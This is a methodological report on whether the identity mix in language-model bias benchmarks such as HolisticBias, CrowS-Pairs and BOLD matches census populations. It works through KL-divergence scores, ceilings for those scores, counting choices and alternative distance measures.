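# Representativeness of bias-evaluation datasets: comparing the identities in prompts with census and survey populations

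## What it means for a bias benchmark to be representative

A bias benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or sentences that researchers use to test whether a language model treats social groups differently. The prompts mention people of various genders, races, religions, ages and other identities, and researchers compare how the model responds to each. A score averaged over all the prompts gives more weight to the groups that appear in more of them. In this report, a benchmark is representative to the degree that its mix of identities matches a real population, such as the residents counted in a national census.

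### Three ways to build one

The easiest way to produce many prompts is to fill slots in a template. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) built the HolisticBias dataset this way in *I'm sorry to hear that*. Each sentence frame takes an identity term and a noun for a person to produce a line such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." They compiled 26 frames and 594 identity terms and combined every term with every noun and every frame, producing about 460,000 sentences. The number of sentences that mention Catholics follows from the word list rather than from a decision about how many there should be, so a group with ten terms gets roughly ten times as many sentences as a group with one.

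*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses minimal pairs, which are sentences written by crowdworkers that differ only in the words identifying a group. One sentence describes "a very important discovery, one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other replaces "female" with "male". The benchmark measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence; a model without the stereotypes should score 50%. The set has 1,508 pairs on nine types of bias, with 516 on race or colour and 60 on disability, so a single score for the whole set weights race more than eight times as heavily as disability. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) still used the set to test models.

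Prompts can also come from text that people wrote for other reasons. For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took the openings of Wikipedia sentences and had the model continue them. "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who" is one of their 23,679 prompts, which cover 43 groups in five domains (profession, gender, race, religious belief and political ideology). They worried that hand-picked prompts might misstate how much bias a model shows when it meets more natural ones. But the mix of prompts then depends largely on Wikipedia, and 7,657 of them concern race while only 639 concern religion. A prompt can also imply an identity without naming it. "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able" belongs to the race domain because of who Isaac Hayes was.

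### The terms of the comparison

Smith and colleagues use the term *descriptor* for a word or phrase in a prompt that names an identity, such as "Deaf" or "Catholic", and the term can be used for any benchmark. An *axis* is one dimension of identity, such as religion, age or race. HolisticBias has thirteen axes. Population statistics usually come in broader groups than descriptors do, so a comparison also needs *categories*, which are the groups within an axis.

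The *dataset distribution* is the share of a benchmark's counted items that falls in each category of an axis. The *reference distribution* is the set of shares to compare it with, usually from a census or survey. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for religion in HolisticBias. They counted 14,346 sentences on that axis and sorted them into two categories, Christian (44.4%) and non-Christian (55.6%). In this example, "Catholic" is a descriptor, religion is the axis and Christian is the category. Their reference distribution for the United States was 63% Christian and 37% non-Christian, so the non-Christian share in HolisticBias is about one and a half times the share in the US population.

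### Mentions, authors and outputs

That comparison concerns whom the prompts mention, but people who ask whether a benchmark is representative sometimes mean who wrote or labelled it. Nangia and colleagues recruited only workers in the United States, through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and collected five further annotations for each pair. They acknowledge that the set therefore covers only what Americans widely recognise as bias. Smith and colleagues did more to consult the people their prompts describe. More than two dozen contributors helped with the list of descriptors, including members of Black, Latinx and LGBTQ+ communities and experts on preferred language about disability.

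Wide authorship of this kind probably improves the vocabulary, but it does not bring the proportions of identities closer to a census. In a template design it may push them further away, because every term a community adds produces more sentences about that community. Five people from one town could write a benchmark that matches census proportions exactly and still get most of the stereotypes wrong.

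Whether a model's *outputs* resemble some population is a question about the model. It arises, for example, when researchers have a model answer a survey in place of people. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on this question across 211 papers: 29% reach a positive conclusion, 34% a partly positive one and 32% a negative one. In 36% of the papers, the researchers define no target population, and 45% of those papers reach a positive conclusion, compared with 22% of the papers that explicitly study the United States.

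A dataset is representative only of a particular population. Comparing a benchmark with a census shows only how well the identities mentioned in its prompts match the chosen population. It can't establish anything about the benchmark's authors or the model's opinions.

### Miniature and coverage

Statisticians have argued over the word "representative" for more than a century. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute that one could study part of a population instead of counting everyone. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces what followed. Kiær promised an "approximate miniature" of the population, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. For one of his samples, he used census data to set how many people to take from each county, chose districts that reflected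 the main industries and the geography, and afterwards corrected proportions that were wrong, such as those for occupation. On Chasalow and Levy's reading, this sample was representative because it matched the population, regardless of how he picked individuals.

In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. A sample drawn by a representative method can be quite disproportionate, provided the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly. This approach hardly works for a bias benchmark. Nobody drew identities such as the Catholic grandmother from a population with known probabilities, so there are no selection weights to apply, and we have to return to Kiær's question of whether the proportions match.

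By the end of the 1970s the term had so many uses that William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers to disentangle them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, summarise the six meanings they found:

- praise for the data, with no argument behind it;
- the absence of selective forces in choosing the sample;
- a miniature of the population;
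- a typical or ideal specimen;
- coverage of the population;
- a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later.

Miniature and coverage are the two notions of representativeness that matter for benchmarks. In a miniature, each group has the same relative size as in the population. Coverage requires that the sample include the population's variety. A strict version requires at least one observation from every relevant part of the population, in any proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname the miniature "the model train set" and coverage "Noah's Ark".

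The 516 race pairs of CrowS-Pairs illustrate the difference. Suppose each pair counts towards one group, and take the US shares that Zhang and colleagues use elsewhere in their survey: 58.9% White, 19.1% Hispanic, 13.6% Black, 6.3% Asian and 2.1% other. A miniature of the US population would have about 304 White pairs, 99 Hispanic, 70 Black, 33 Asian and 11 for everybody else. Eleven pairs are too few to learn much from, because a model that chose between the sentences at random with equal probability would pick the stereotype in eight or more of them about one time in nine. A benchmark designed for coverage might instead have about a hundred pairs for each of the five groups, but it would no longer match the US population.

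Most people who build datasets seem to want coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They found the coverage notion in 66 and the miniature notion in 15, with some papers using more than one notion. Among 32 dataset papers at a computer-vision conference the same year, the counts were 27 and 10. A comparison with census proportions tests whether a dataset is a miniature of the population, which many dataset makers may never have intended.

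A sample can match a population only in certain respects. Chasalow and Levy point out that matching on every variable at once is an unattainable ideal, because nobody can check every variable and the match would also have to hold for combinations of variables. A benchmark might have the right shares of women and Muslims but still contain no Muslim women. Comparing one axis at a time, as with religion above, cannot detect that.

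### Representativeness as a measured quantity

Zhang and colleagues quantify the miniature sense in their survey. To help researchers choose among fairness datasets, they examined the datasets themselves, which earlier surveys had mostly treated as supporting material. They define four kinds of dataset bias. Three concern labels that differ by group, stereotyped associations between words, and scoring tools that rate groups differently. The fourth, *representativeness bias*, occurs when the distribution of protected attributes (identities such as gender or race) in a dataset differs from that of a "known or assumed reference population".

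The word "assumed" gives Zhang and colleagues considerable freedom in choosing a reference distribution. For axes without reliable statistics, they fall back on a *uniform target*, in which every category has the same share. The word "bias" is slightly misleading, since a dataset may depart from the reference distribution deliberately. Zhang and colleagues find a marked mismatch between the US labour force and WinoBias, a test of how systems resolve pronouns, because WinoBias uses each of forty occupations equally often. They describe that design as a means of controlled diagnosis.

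Zhang and colleagues searched four academic databases, chiefly for "fairness datasets" and "fairness benchmarks", and followed up the references in the papers they selected and in earlier surveys. They kept a dataset only if its main purpose was to detect unjustified harm to individuals or groups, its makers had documented its construction, and citations or real deployments showed that people used it. Sixteen of the 137 candidates met these criteria. The current abstract gives the number of benchmarks as twenty-four, but the overview tables list nine "counterfactual" datasets and seven "prompt-based" ones, so sixteen is the safer figure. The counterfactual datasets, which include HolisticBias and CrowS-Pairs, mostly compare near-identical inputs. In the prompt-based datasets, which include BOLD, the model completes a text or answers a question. Given the selection criteria, the sixteen show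 what researchers commonly use, mostly in English, but are a poor guide to fairness datasets in general.

To measure representativeness bias on one axis, an auditor goes through four steps:

1. Count the identities that the prompts mention.
2. Choose a reference population and obtain its shares.
3. Apply a *mapping*, a rule that assigns each descriptor to a category of the reference distribution or drops it. Whatever the named categories leave out goes into a *residual category*, usually labelled "Other".
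4. Compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the dataset distribution from the reference distribution, a number that is zero when the two are identical and positive when they differ.

The result is the benchmark's *representativeness score*, which Zhang and colleagues write as B_rep. A benchmark has a separate score for each axis, and these scores can differ widely. For HolisticBias, Zhang and colleagues report 0.0003 on gender, 0.0707 on religion and 0.9260 on race and ethnicity.

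## How the KL divergence scores the mismatch

Zhang and colleagues compute the representativeness score as

B_rep = Σ_a P_D(a) × log[P_D(a) / P_P(a)]

The sum runs over the categories a of the axis, and P_D(a) and P_P(a) are the shares of category a in the dataset and reference distributions. The ratio in the brackets is 1 for a group with the same share in both, 2 for a group with twice its population share and ½ for a group with half of it. The logarithms of these ratios are 0, log 2 and −log 2. Weighting each logarithm by P_D(a) makes B_rep the average log ratio over the benchmark's prompts, with each prompt assigned its group's ratio.

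The score is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same mismatch scores about 44% higher in bits. Zhang and colleagues write "log" without a base, but where they list the shares behind a score, the score usually matches a calculation in nats.

### BOLD's scores, term by term

In BOLD, the benchmark of Wikipedia sentence openings, 64% of the gender prompts concern men. Zhang and colleagues compare this with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which are 51.2% male and 48.8% female. The two terms are:

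- men: 0.64 × ln(0.64 / 0.512) = 0.64 × 0.223 = 0.143
- women: 0.36 × ln(0.36 / 0.488) = 0.36 × (−0.304) = −0.110

They add up to 0.033 nats, or 0.048 bits. The published score is 0.0329, and rounding in the 64% accounts for the difference. (Recomputed figures, here and below, are fresh arithmetic on the shares that Zhang and colleagues list. They are not results from the survey.)

The women's term is negative because women have a smaller share of the prompts than of the population, as is true of every under-represented group. The total can't be negative, however, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. Substituting x = P_P(a)/P_D(a), multiplying by P_D(a) and adding up over the categories gives −B_rep on the left side. The right side is at most the sum of the reference shares minus the sum of the dataset shares, which is 1 − 1 = 0. Less formally, the negative terms can't outweigh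 the positive ones because each group's log ratio is weighted by its share of the benchmark, which is larger than its population share only when the term is positive.

A shortage of one group therefore raises the score only through the resulting excess of other groups. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the formula with BBQ, a question-answering benchmark in which Indigenous identities make up less than 2% of the items, against about 5% of the US population. If the shares are exactly 2% and 5% and everyone else is in one category, the Indigenous term is −0.018 and the term for everyone else is 0.030. The total is only 0.012 nats, so a small group can have less than half its population share in a dataset with little effect on the score.

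Small gaps also add disproportionately little to the score, which grows with the square of the gap near a perfect match. If BOLD's male share were 57.6%, halfway between its actual value and the reference, the score would be 0.008, about a quarter of the actual 0.033.

BOLD does worse on the other two axes, religion and race. Its religion prompts are 73% non-Christian, against 37% in the reference, for a score of 0.2710. Its race score is 0.3925, and Zhang and colleagues summarise the imbalance as too many White prompts (63.2% against 57.8%) and too few Hispanic ones (1.3% against 18.7%). Explaining a benchmark's poor score requires the individual terms as well as the total. Here, the White term is 0.056 and the Hispanic term is −0.035, so together they contribute about 0.02 of the 0.39. The rest must come from the other 35.5% of prompts, which concern groups that make up only 23.5% of the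 reference.

### Reversing the two distributions

The KL divergence isn't symmetric. Zhang and colleagues put the dataset distribution first, so each group's log ratio is weighted by its share of the dataset. If the reference came first, the weights would be population shares, and the under-represented groups would have the positive terms.

RealToxicityPrompts is a good example because Zhang and colleagues list all of its race shares, which are estimated from names in the prompts. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentence openings from web text, which researchers use to measure how often a model continues harmless text with something toxic.

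| Group | Prompts | Reference | Term (nats) | Term with the distributions reversed | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.8% | 58.9% | −0.130 | 0.174 | 0.74 |
| Black | 35.9% | 13.6% | 0.348 | −0.132 | 2.64 |
| Asian | 14.8% | 6.3% | 0.126 | −0.054 | 2.35 |
| Hispanic | 4.5% | 19.1% | −0.065 | 0.276 | 0.24 |
| Other | 1.0% | 2.1% | −0.007 | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.273 | 0.280 | |

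The two directions of the KL divergence give similar totals for different reasons. In the published direction, most of the score comes from the excess of Black prompts. In the reversed direction, the largest term comes from the shortage of Hispanic prompts. The reversed direction seems better suited to an auditor who worries mainly about who is left out, but it becomes infinite if even one group has no prompts, and bias benchmarks often omit groups.

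### Empty cells

In the published direction, a group with no prompts adds nothing directly to the divergence. Its term is 0 × log 0, which equals zero by convention because x log x approaches zero as x does. The omission still affects the divergence indirectly, because the remaining groups must make up the missing share of prompts.

The Equity Evaluation Corpus shows how much this matters. It has 8,640 template sentences for testing whether sentiment-analysis systems score emotional statements differently by race or gender. Half of the sentences that indicate a race do so with African-American names and half with European ones, and no other race appears. Against the five-way reference in the table, the score is

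0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.136) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.589) = 0.651 − 0.082 = 0.569 nats

Zhang and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.2475. Deleting the three absent groups from the reference and rescaling the other two to 18.8% Black and 81.2% White gives exactly this number. The deletion more than halves the score, even though the deleted groups are the ones the corpus fails to cover. It also seems inconsistent with the accompanying text, where they write that African-American mentions are about 3.7 times over-represented, because that ratio (50% over 13.6%) uses the full reference.

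If the groups in a benchmark make up a share c of the population, the score against the full reference equals the score against the reduced one plus ln(1/c). Here c is 72.5%, and ln(1/0.725) is 0.322, which is the difference between 0.569 and 0.2475. The same formula gives the score for a benchmark that omits a group but keeps everyone else in proportion. Omitting a group with 5% of the population gives a score of ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, which is less than the 0.071 that HolisticBias scores on religion for having too many non-Christians.

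In the opposite case, where the benchmark includes a group that the reference lacks, the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite. This can happen in practice because official statistics often have fewer categories than a benchmark. Winogender, which tests how systems resolve pronouns, has 720 sentences, divided equally among "he", "she" and singular "they". A reference with only male and female categories has no share for the "they" sentences.

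The usual remedy is smoothing, or replacing the zero with a tiny share. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, adjusted datasets to make the shares of the sexes or races more equal, and used the KL divergence to measure how far the adjusted data were from the original. Their method can produce combinations of attributes that the original data lack, so they gave each missing combination a probability of about 10⁻⁷ before computing the divergence. They did this for a dataset on criminal defendants with 144 possible combinations and for another dataset with 504. For a version of the defendant dataset with about 1.4 × 10¹¹ possible combinations, most of which never occur, they compared covariance matrices instead.

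Smoothing makes the score finite, but the score then depends on the tiny share substituted for zero. With 10⁻⁷ for the missing category, Winogender would score about 4.7 nats against the male/female reference. With 10⁻¹⁰, the same comparison would score about 7.0. If a fraction s of the prompts falls into groups that the reference lacks, each tenfold reduction in the substituted share adds 2.3 × s nats. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem for Winogender by comparing it with a uniform target over the three pronouns, which gives a score of zero. An auditor who smooths should report the substituted share, and preferably also the percentage of prompts in the missing groups, which is easier to interpret than the score.

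### A ceiling for checking published scores

When every group has a positive reference share, the score has a maximum. P_D(a) is never more than 1, so each logarithm is at most log[1/P_P(a)], and this is largest for the rarest group in the reference. An average of such logarithms can't exceed the largest one. Hence

B_rep ≤ log(1 / smallest reference share)

A benchmark reaches the ceiling when all of its prompts concern the rarest group.

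With the references that Zhang and colleagues use for the United States, the ceiling, or worst possible score, is 0.72 nats for gender, 0.99 for religion and 3.86 for race. BOLD's scores are about 5%, 27% and 10% of these ceilings, respectively. Race has the highest raw score, but religion comes closest to its ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling is a crude adjustment that depends heavily on the size of the smallest category, but it is less crude than comparing raw scores across axes. The score also depends on the number of categories, since merging two of them can lower it but never raise it.

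No correct score can exceed the ceiling, so it also provides a quick check on published numbers. Most of the scores in the survey pass, but two are above the ceiling. Many of the passing scores can be reproduced to within rounding from the listed shares, including both scores for RealToxicityPrompts and all three for HolisticBias.

GAP is a set of 8,908 examples from Wikipedia in which a system must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. Zhang and colleagues compare its pronouns with those in Wikipedia biographies, 25% of which are female and 75% male, and report a score of 3.8490. The highest possible score against that reference is ln 4, which is 1.39 nats or 2 bits, so the reported score is too high in either unit.

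The correct score is uncertain because the shares that Zhang and colleagues list are inconsistent. Their totals are 42.8% for female pronouns and 48.5% for male ones, leaving 8.7% unaccounted for. Rescaling these totals to 100% gives a score of about 0.11 nats. But the individual pronouns listed under each total ("her" 27.7%, "his" 25.3% and so on) add up to 50.1% female and 49.9% male, which gives about 0.145. The even split is more plausible because the makers of GAP enforced a one-to-one ratio. Both scores indicate a modest departure from Wikipedia, whereas the published score made it look extreme. Zhang and colleagues are right that the departure is in a "corrective direction", but this is clear from the shares and not from the score, which is positive whichever group is overrepresented.

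The other impossible score belongs to RedditBias, a collection of comments and phrases from Reddit that link group names with negative attributes. Zhang and colleagues report 17.75 bits for its four axes together, after an earlier estimate of 14.51. They don't explain how they combined the axes, so the fairest test is to be generous and add up all four ceilings:

- gender, smallest share 48.8%: 1.0 bits
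- religion, smallest share 37%: 1.4 bits
- sexual orientation, smallest share 7.2%: 3.8 bits
- race, smallest share 2.1%: 5.6 bits

The sum is about 11.8 bits, and both estimates exceed it. The race figure assumes the same five-way reference as in the table, which fits the quoted White and Hispanic shares. Pooling the four axes into one distribution would lower the ceiling to about 7.6 bits. For one distribution to score 17.75 bits, it would need a reference category with a share below about 1 in 220,000, and none of the four axes has a group that rare.

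Smoothing is a likely cause in both cases, though the listed shares can't confirm it. If the computation compared individual words such as "mom" with reference categories such as "female", the words would have no match in the reference and would receive the substitute share. With a substitute of 10⁻⁷, a single unmatched category holding roughly three quarters of the items would be enough to produce a score near 17.75 bits. If something like this happened, the published score mostly reflects a failure to match labels and doesn't measure how unrepresentative RedditBias is. The dataset may still be very unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues note that terms for LGBTQ+ people appear about seven times as often as the reference share would suggest, as one would expect in a dataset built to collect hateful language.

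### Sampling error

If someone drew N prompts independently from a population that matched the reference exactly, the score would usually be slightly above zero, because the shares in a finite sample rarely equal the population's. With K categories, the average score would be about (K − 1)/(2N) nats. This follows from the standard result that 2N times the score has approximately a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom when the population matches the reference.

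With five categories, a random sample the size of the 516 race pairs in CrowS-Pairs would score about 0.004 on average and would exceed 0.009 about one time in twenty. Zhang and colleagues report 0.2664 for race, so chance does not explain the mismatch. For gender they report 0.0031, from a male share of 55.1% in the dataset against 51.2% in the reference population, and call this a slight over-representation of men. But that score is compatible with no mismatch at all. A random sample of 516 would score above 0.0037 one time in twenty, and CrowS-Pairs has fewer gender pairs than that, since race is its largest category.

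Such calculations need independent draws, and template prompts aren't independent. Treating the 14,346 religion sentences in HolisticBias as independent would give a negligible expected sampling error of 0.00003 nats. But one more sentence frame would add hundreds of sentences without changing any group's share, so the apparent precision would improve while the score stayed the same. The effective sample size is closer to the number of descriptors, and even that is too high because the descriptors aren't a random sample either. The 50/50 split in the Equity Evaluation Corpus is a design decision, so it has no sampling error.

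An auditor could learn more by testing how much the score depends on individual decisions, removing one descriptor at a time, with all of its sentences, and recomputing the score. If dropping a single descriptor changes the score substantially, the score reflects that descriptor more than the benchmark as a whole.

The ordinary methods work better for model outputs. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, had eight image generators produce 1,000 faces under each of seven prompts, such as "a photorealistic portrait of a sad person", and compared the apparent race, age and gender of the faces with the world population. They estimated the sampling error with the bootstrap, which recomputes a statistic on many random resamples of the data. Nearly all the 95% intervals were narrower than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Resampling makes sense for these faces, but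 not for template sentences, because each face is a separate draw from the generator.

### Other distances on the same example

Some of the difficulties above are specific to the KL divergence. The race shares of RealToxicityPrompts, which have a KL score of 0.273 nats, illustrate the results that alternative measures would give.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For RealToxicityPrompts it is 0.308, which means that 30.8% of the prompts would have to change group to match the reference. It is symmetric, always lies between 0 and 1 even when a group's share is zero in either distribution, and is easier to explain than a number of nats. However, it ignores how large a change is relative to the group's original share. Removing the "Other" group, which is 2.1% of the population, gives a distance of 0.021 if the remaining groups grow in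 proportion, and so does lowering the White share from 58.9% to 56.8%. The KL divergence is 0.021 nats in the first case and 0.0009 nats in the second.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the mean of each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two. Every group present in either distribution has a nonzero share in that average, so the result is always finite. It is also symmetric, and in bits it runs from 0 to 1. RealToxicityPrompts scores 0.095 bits. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, used this measure for characters that six language models invented when given a role and a country. The models' scores ranged from 0.508 to 0.606 against targets derived from each country's population. For a benchmark with categories that the census lacks, it is probably the best single number because it needs no smoothing, though few people have any intuition for what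 a score like 0.095 means.

The last column of the table gives *per-group ratios* instead of a single number for the whole dataset. Hispanic people's share of the prompts is 0.24 times their share of the population, and Black people's is 2.64 times theirs. Wei and colleagues report a similar figure for a combination of attributes. The faces of young Black women make up 1.3% of the images on average, a quarter of what the researchers would expect from an unbiased generator.

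Celis and colleagues compare the groups with each other, using the *representation rate*, which is the share of the smallest group divided by that of the largest. A value of 1 means equal shares. They mention the "80% rule" from US employment law as a common relaxation, which corresponds to a rate of 0.8. Using this rule to test representativeness in the miniature sense would be a mistake, because a benchmark that matched the US reference perfectly would have a rate of 0.021/0.589, or 0.04. The 80% threshold works for this test only if one first divides each group's share of the benchmark by its share of the population. RealToxicityPrompts then falls short for White people, Hispanic people and the "Other" group.

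The ratios are the most useful of these measures for repairing a benchmark because they show which groups need more prompts. They are unstable for very small groups, where a few prompts can double a ratio, so it helps to report the counts too.

### The missing threshold

No theory sets how large a score must be before a benchmark counts as unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues state no cutoff and describe their scores inconsistently. They call 0.1603 for the occupations in WinoBias "relatively high" but 0.3970 for the identity categories in HONEST, a set of fill-in-the-blank prompts, "moderate". Differences in the maximum possible score don't explain this, because the HONEST score is 19% of its maximum and the WinoBias score is less than 4% of its own.

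Other researchers judge a KL divergence by comparing it with another method's result. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) builds synthetic data for fairness tests when the protected attribute and the outcome are in separate datasets. The KL divergence of its synthetic data from the real data averaged 0.002 for race and 0.001 for sex, which is low compared with 0.132 and 0.048 for a standard synthetic-data generator. This shows that one method beats another on the same task, but it gives no reason to treat 0.002 as a limit elsewhere.

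Yamani and Baslyman (2024) set a threshold in their framework for judging the diversity of generated images. They convert the KL divergence to exp(−KL), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the mismatch grows. (Their printed formula subtracts this from 1, but the most diverse occupations in their table have the highest scores, which is consistent with exp(−KL) alone.) In their framework, a regulator chooses the cutoff, or the reviewer does if there is no regulator. They found no regulation to follow, so they picked 0.70, which they call lenient. They also scored the same images using 1 minus the total variation distance. With automatic race labels, the images of bakers scored 0.712 using KL and 0.672 using total variation, so they pass only on the KL score.

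A cutoff of 0.70 corresponds to 0.357 nats and would work badly if applied to every axis. A benchmark with 90% male prompts would pass on gender, at 0.349 nats against the US reference, while BOLD would fail on race, at 0.3925 nats.

A baseline is a better guide than a fixed cutoff, because a score that looks high can still be worse than what a trivial method achieves. *Population Fidelity* (2026) includes an example from research on whether language models can reproduce the survey answers of different demographic groups. A prediction that gave every group the same average answer reached an accuracy of 0.848 to 0.915, depending on the question, and beat the median model on every question.

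One simple way to build a benchmark is to write the same number of prompts for each category. With the five race categories in the table, this equal split would score 0.55 nats against the US reference. RealToxicityPrompts (0.273), CrowS-Pairs (0.266) and BOLD (0.393) are closer to the US population than that, while HolisticBias (0.926) is further away.

Even a well-chosen baseline shows only whether a score is large. Zheng and colleagues argue that judging fairness from a divergence also requires explaining why the reference is the right standard and what a departure from it means. They replaced their population targets with equal shares for every category and left the generated characters unchanged. Individual scores changed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a threshold set for one reference would be meaningless for the other.

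## Counting the identities in the prompts

To obtain a dataset distribution, an auditor first has to decide what to count. Consider an invented benchmark with two prompts:

- "Two Catholics and a Muslim shared a taxi."
- "The Baptist thanked the Muslim, and the Muslim smiled."

| Unit | Christian | Muslim | Christian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mention the group | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Mentions | 2 | 3 | 40% |
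| Distinct descriptors | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| People described | 3 | 2 | 60% |

A census counts people, so the last row is the closest match to population statistics. But a benchmark's overall score is usually an average over prompts, so measuring how much each group contributes to it requires counting prompts. This requires a rule for prompts that mention several groups. Here each prompt counts once for each religion it mentions, so two prompts produce a total of four.

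Zhang and colleagues' formal definition assigns each item in a dataset one protected attribute, which avoids the problem. In practice, the unit they count varies. They count pronouns in GAP, words such as "mom" and "wife" in RedditBias, and sentence pairs in SNLI, a corpus discussed below. Scores for different benchmarks therefore aren't strictly comparable, even on the same axis.

### Templates reproduce the word list

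A template benchmark is fully crossed if every descriptor appears in every sentence frame. With F frames and n descriptors, of which n_a are in category a, the benchmark has F × n sentences, and F × n_a of them are in category a. The category's share is therefore n_a / n, regardless of the number of frames.

Suppose a benchmark has ten frames and four descriptors for race: "White", "Black", "Asian" and "Hispanic". Each group then has ten of the forty sentences. The table shows the effect of adding one synonym, with scores against the five-way US reference from the previous section.

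| Descriptor list | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four original descriptors | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.350 |
| With "Latino" added | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.388 |
| With "Caucasian" added | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.163 |

Adding "Caucasian" more than halves the score, although the benchmark covers exactly the same groups as before.

The first row is also the distribution of a real benchmark, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which tests whether models favour some groups when they decide who should receive financial help. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for money and made a version of each for every combination of four races and two genders, which gives 600 appeals, 150 for each race. The equal shares let Lukk compare the groups under identical conditions, but they are not estimates of how many people of each race need help.

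Readers can sometimes infer the makeup of a word list from the published shares of prompts. In a version of HONEST with eight identity categories, Zhang and colleagues find that 38.3% of the prompts concern queer genders and 2.1% concern people who aren't queer. These figures match 18/47 and 1/47, so they fit a list of 47 terms with only one non-queer term. A second non-queer term would have roughly doubled that group's share.

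A list of identity terms can set the proportions of a dataset even when people write the sentences. For the stereotype benchmark StereoSet, crowdworkers each received a target term, such as "Arab" or "girl", and wrote sentences about it. Of the 321 target terms, 149 (46.4%) concern race and 12 (3.7%) concern religion. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same shares for the finished items, 46.3% and 3.8%. Each term evidently received about the same number of items, so the choice of terms set the distribution.

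### Minimal pairs push shares towards one half

Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers write the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs, with one sentence about a disadvantaged group and the other about an advantaged group. If an axis has only two categories and the auditor counts both sentences, each category gets 50% of the total, whatever the crowdworkers chose to write about.

Zhang and colleagues put foreign-born, disabled and non-straight people at exactly 50% each and call all three over-represented. The table compares these figures with the share of all 1,508 pairs that are tagged with the relevant type of bias (nationality, disability or sexual orientation).

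| Group | Published share | US reference | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born | 50% | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| Disabled | 50% | 22.1% | 4.0% |
| Non-straight | 50% | 7.2% | 5.6% |

By the second count, all three groups are under-represented. That count also has a weakness, because it treats the 1,448 pairs with other tags as if they described people without disabilities, when most of them probably don't mention disability at all. Unlike a census, which records everyone's disability status, a sentence can leave it out, so an auditor has to decide how to count the sentences that do.

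The published figures are the less informative of the two because they would be the same for every minimal-pair dataset. With both shares fixed at one half, the representativeness score reduces to −½ ln[4p(1 − p)], which depends only on p, the group's share of the reference population. The score is 0.36 nats for foreign-born people, 0.19 for disabled people and 0.66 for non-straight people.

Some real pairs don't fit the two-category scheme. One nationality pair contrasts people from the Middle East with people from Canada, who are also foreigners in the United States. A disability pair contrasts "mentally ill people" with "White people". An auditor who counted every group named would add the sentence about White people to the White total on the race axis.

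Race has more than two categories, so the count can show something about the crowdworkers' choices. The race score of 0.27 comes from Zhang and colleagues' count, in which 40.1% of the mentions were Black, 44.3% White and 5.3% Hispanic. The White share is close to half because White people are usually the contrasting group. If they are always the contrasting group, then excluding them leaves mentions that are about 72% Black and 10% Hispanic. In the reference population, Black people make up 33% of those who aren't White, and Hispanic people 46%. The shortage of Hispanic stereotypes in the dataset is therefore real, and larger than the published White share suggests.

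The low gender score (0.003) is weak evidence of balanced writing, because a pair that changes "female" to "male" adds one mention of each gender.

### Keyword searches

Text that people wrote for other purposes has no descriptor list, so auditors have to find the identities themselves, most simply by searching for keywords. Zhang and colleagues searched SNLI this way. SNLI is a large, general-purpose corpus for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. They list it under "Bias NLI", their name for a family of datasets that apply this task to social bias, but its gender balance doesn't apply to the template-based datasets in that family, whose gender shares depend on their word lists.

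A search of both sentences in all 570,152 pairs for words such as "he", "she", "father" and "girl" found a gender in 434,367 pairs, or 76.2%. Of these, 78.1% were male and 21.9% female. The score is 0.155 against the same US reference used for BOLD.

The unmatched 23.8% of pairs could change the score considerably. If they were all about women, the male share would fall to 59.5% and the score to 0.014. If they were all about men, the figures would be 83.3% and 0.23. Both cases are extreme, and many of these pairs may be about nobody in particular or people whose gender isn't stated. But men are the majority even in the first case, so the direction of the imbalance holds as long as the matches are correct.

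Keyword matching can go wrong in several ways. A pair may mention both a man and a woman, and the published shares add up to 100% without showing how such pairs were assigned. A search that checks for male words first and stops at the first match would count all of them as male. A search that ignores word boundaries would find "man" in "woman" and "he" in "the". Keywords also miss gender when only a name conveys it, and they rarely identify non-binary people, because "they" usually refers to several people.

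Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They left out a comparison of sentiment and toxicity scores between groups because they considered keyword matching too unreliable for it in this dataset, but they still used keyword matching for the representativeness score. This is defensible if the score describes only which words occur, because a keyword shows that a sentence mentions a group. It doesn't show who wrote the sentence or whether the sentence is mainly about that group.

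### Names as evidence of gender and race

The race score of 0.273 for RealToxicityPrompts is based on names in the prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used names to estimate that the prompts were 71.4% male, which gives a gender score of 0.0845.

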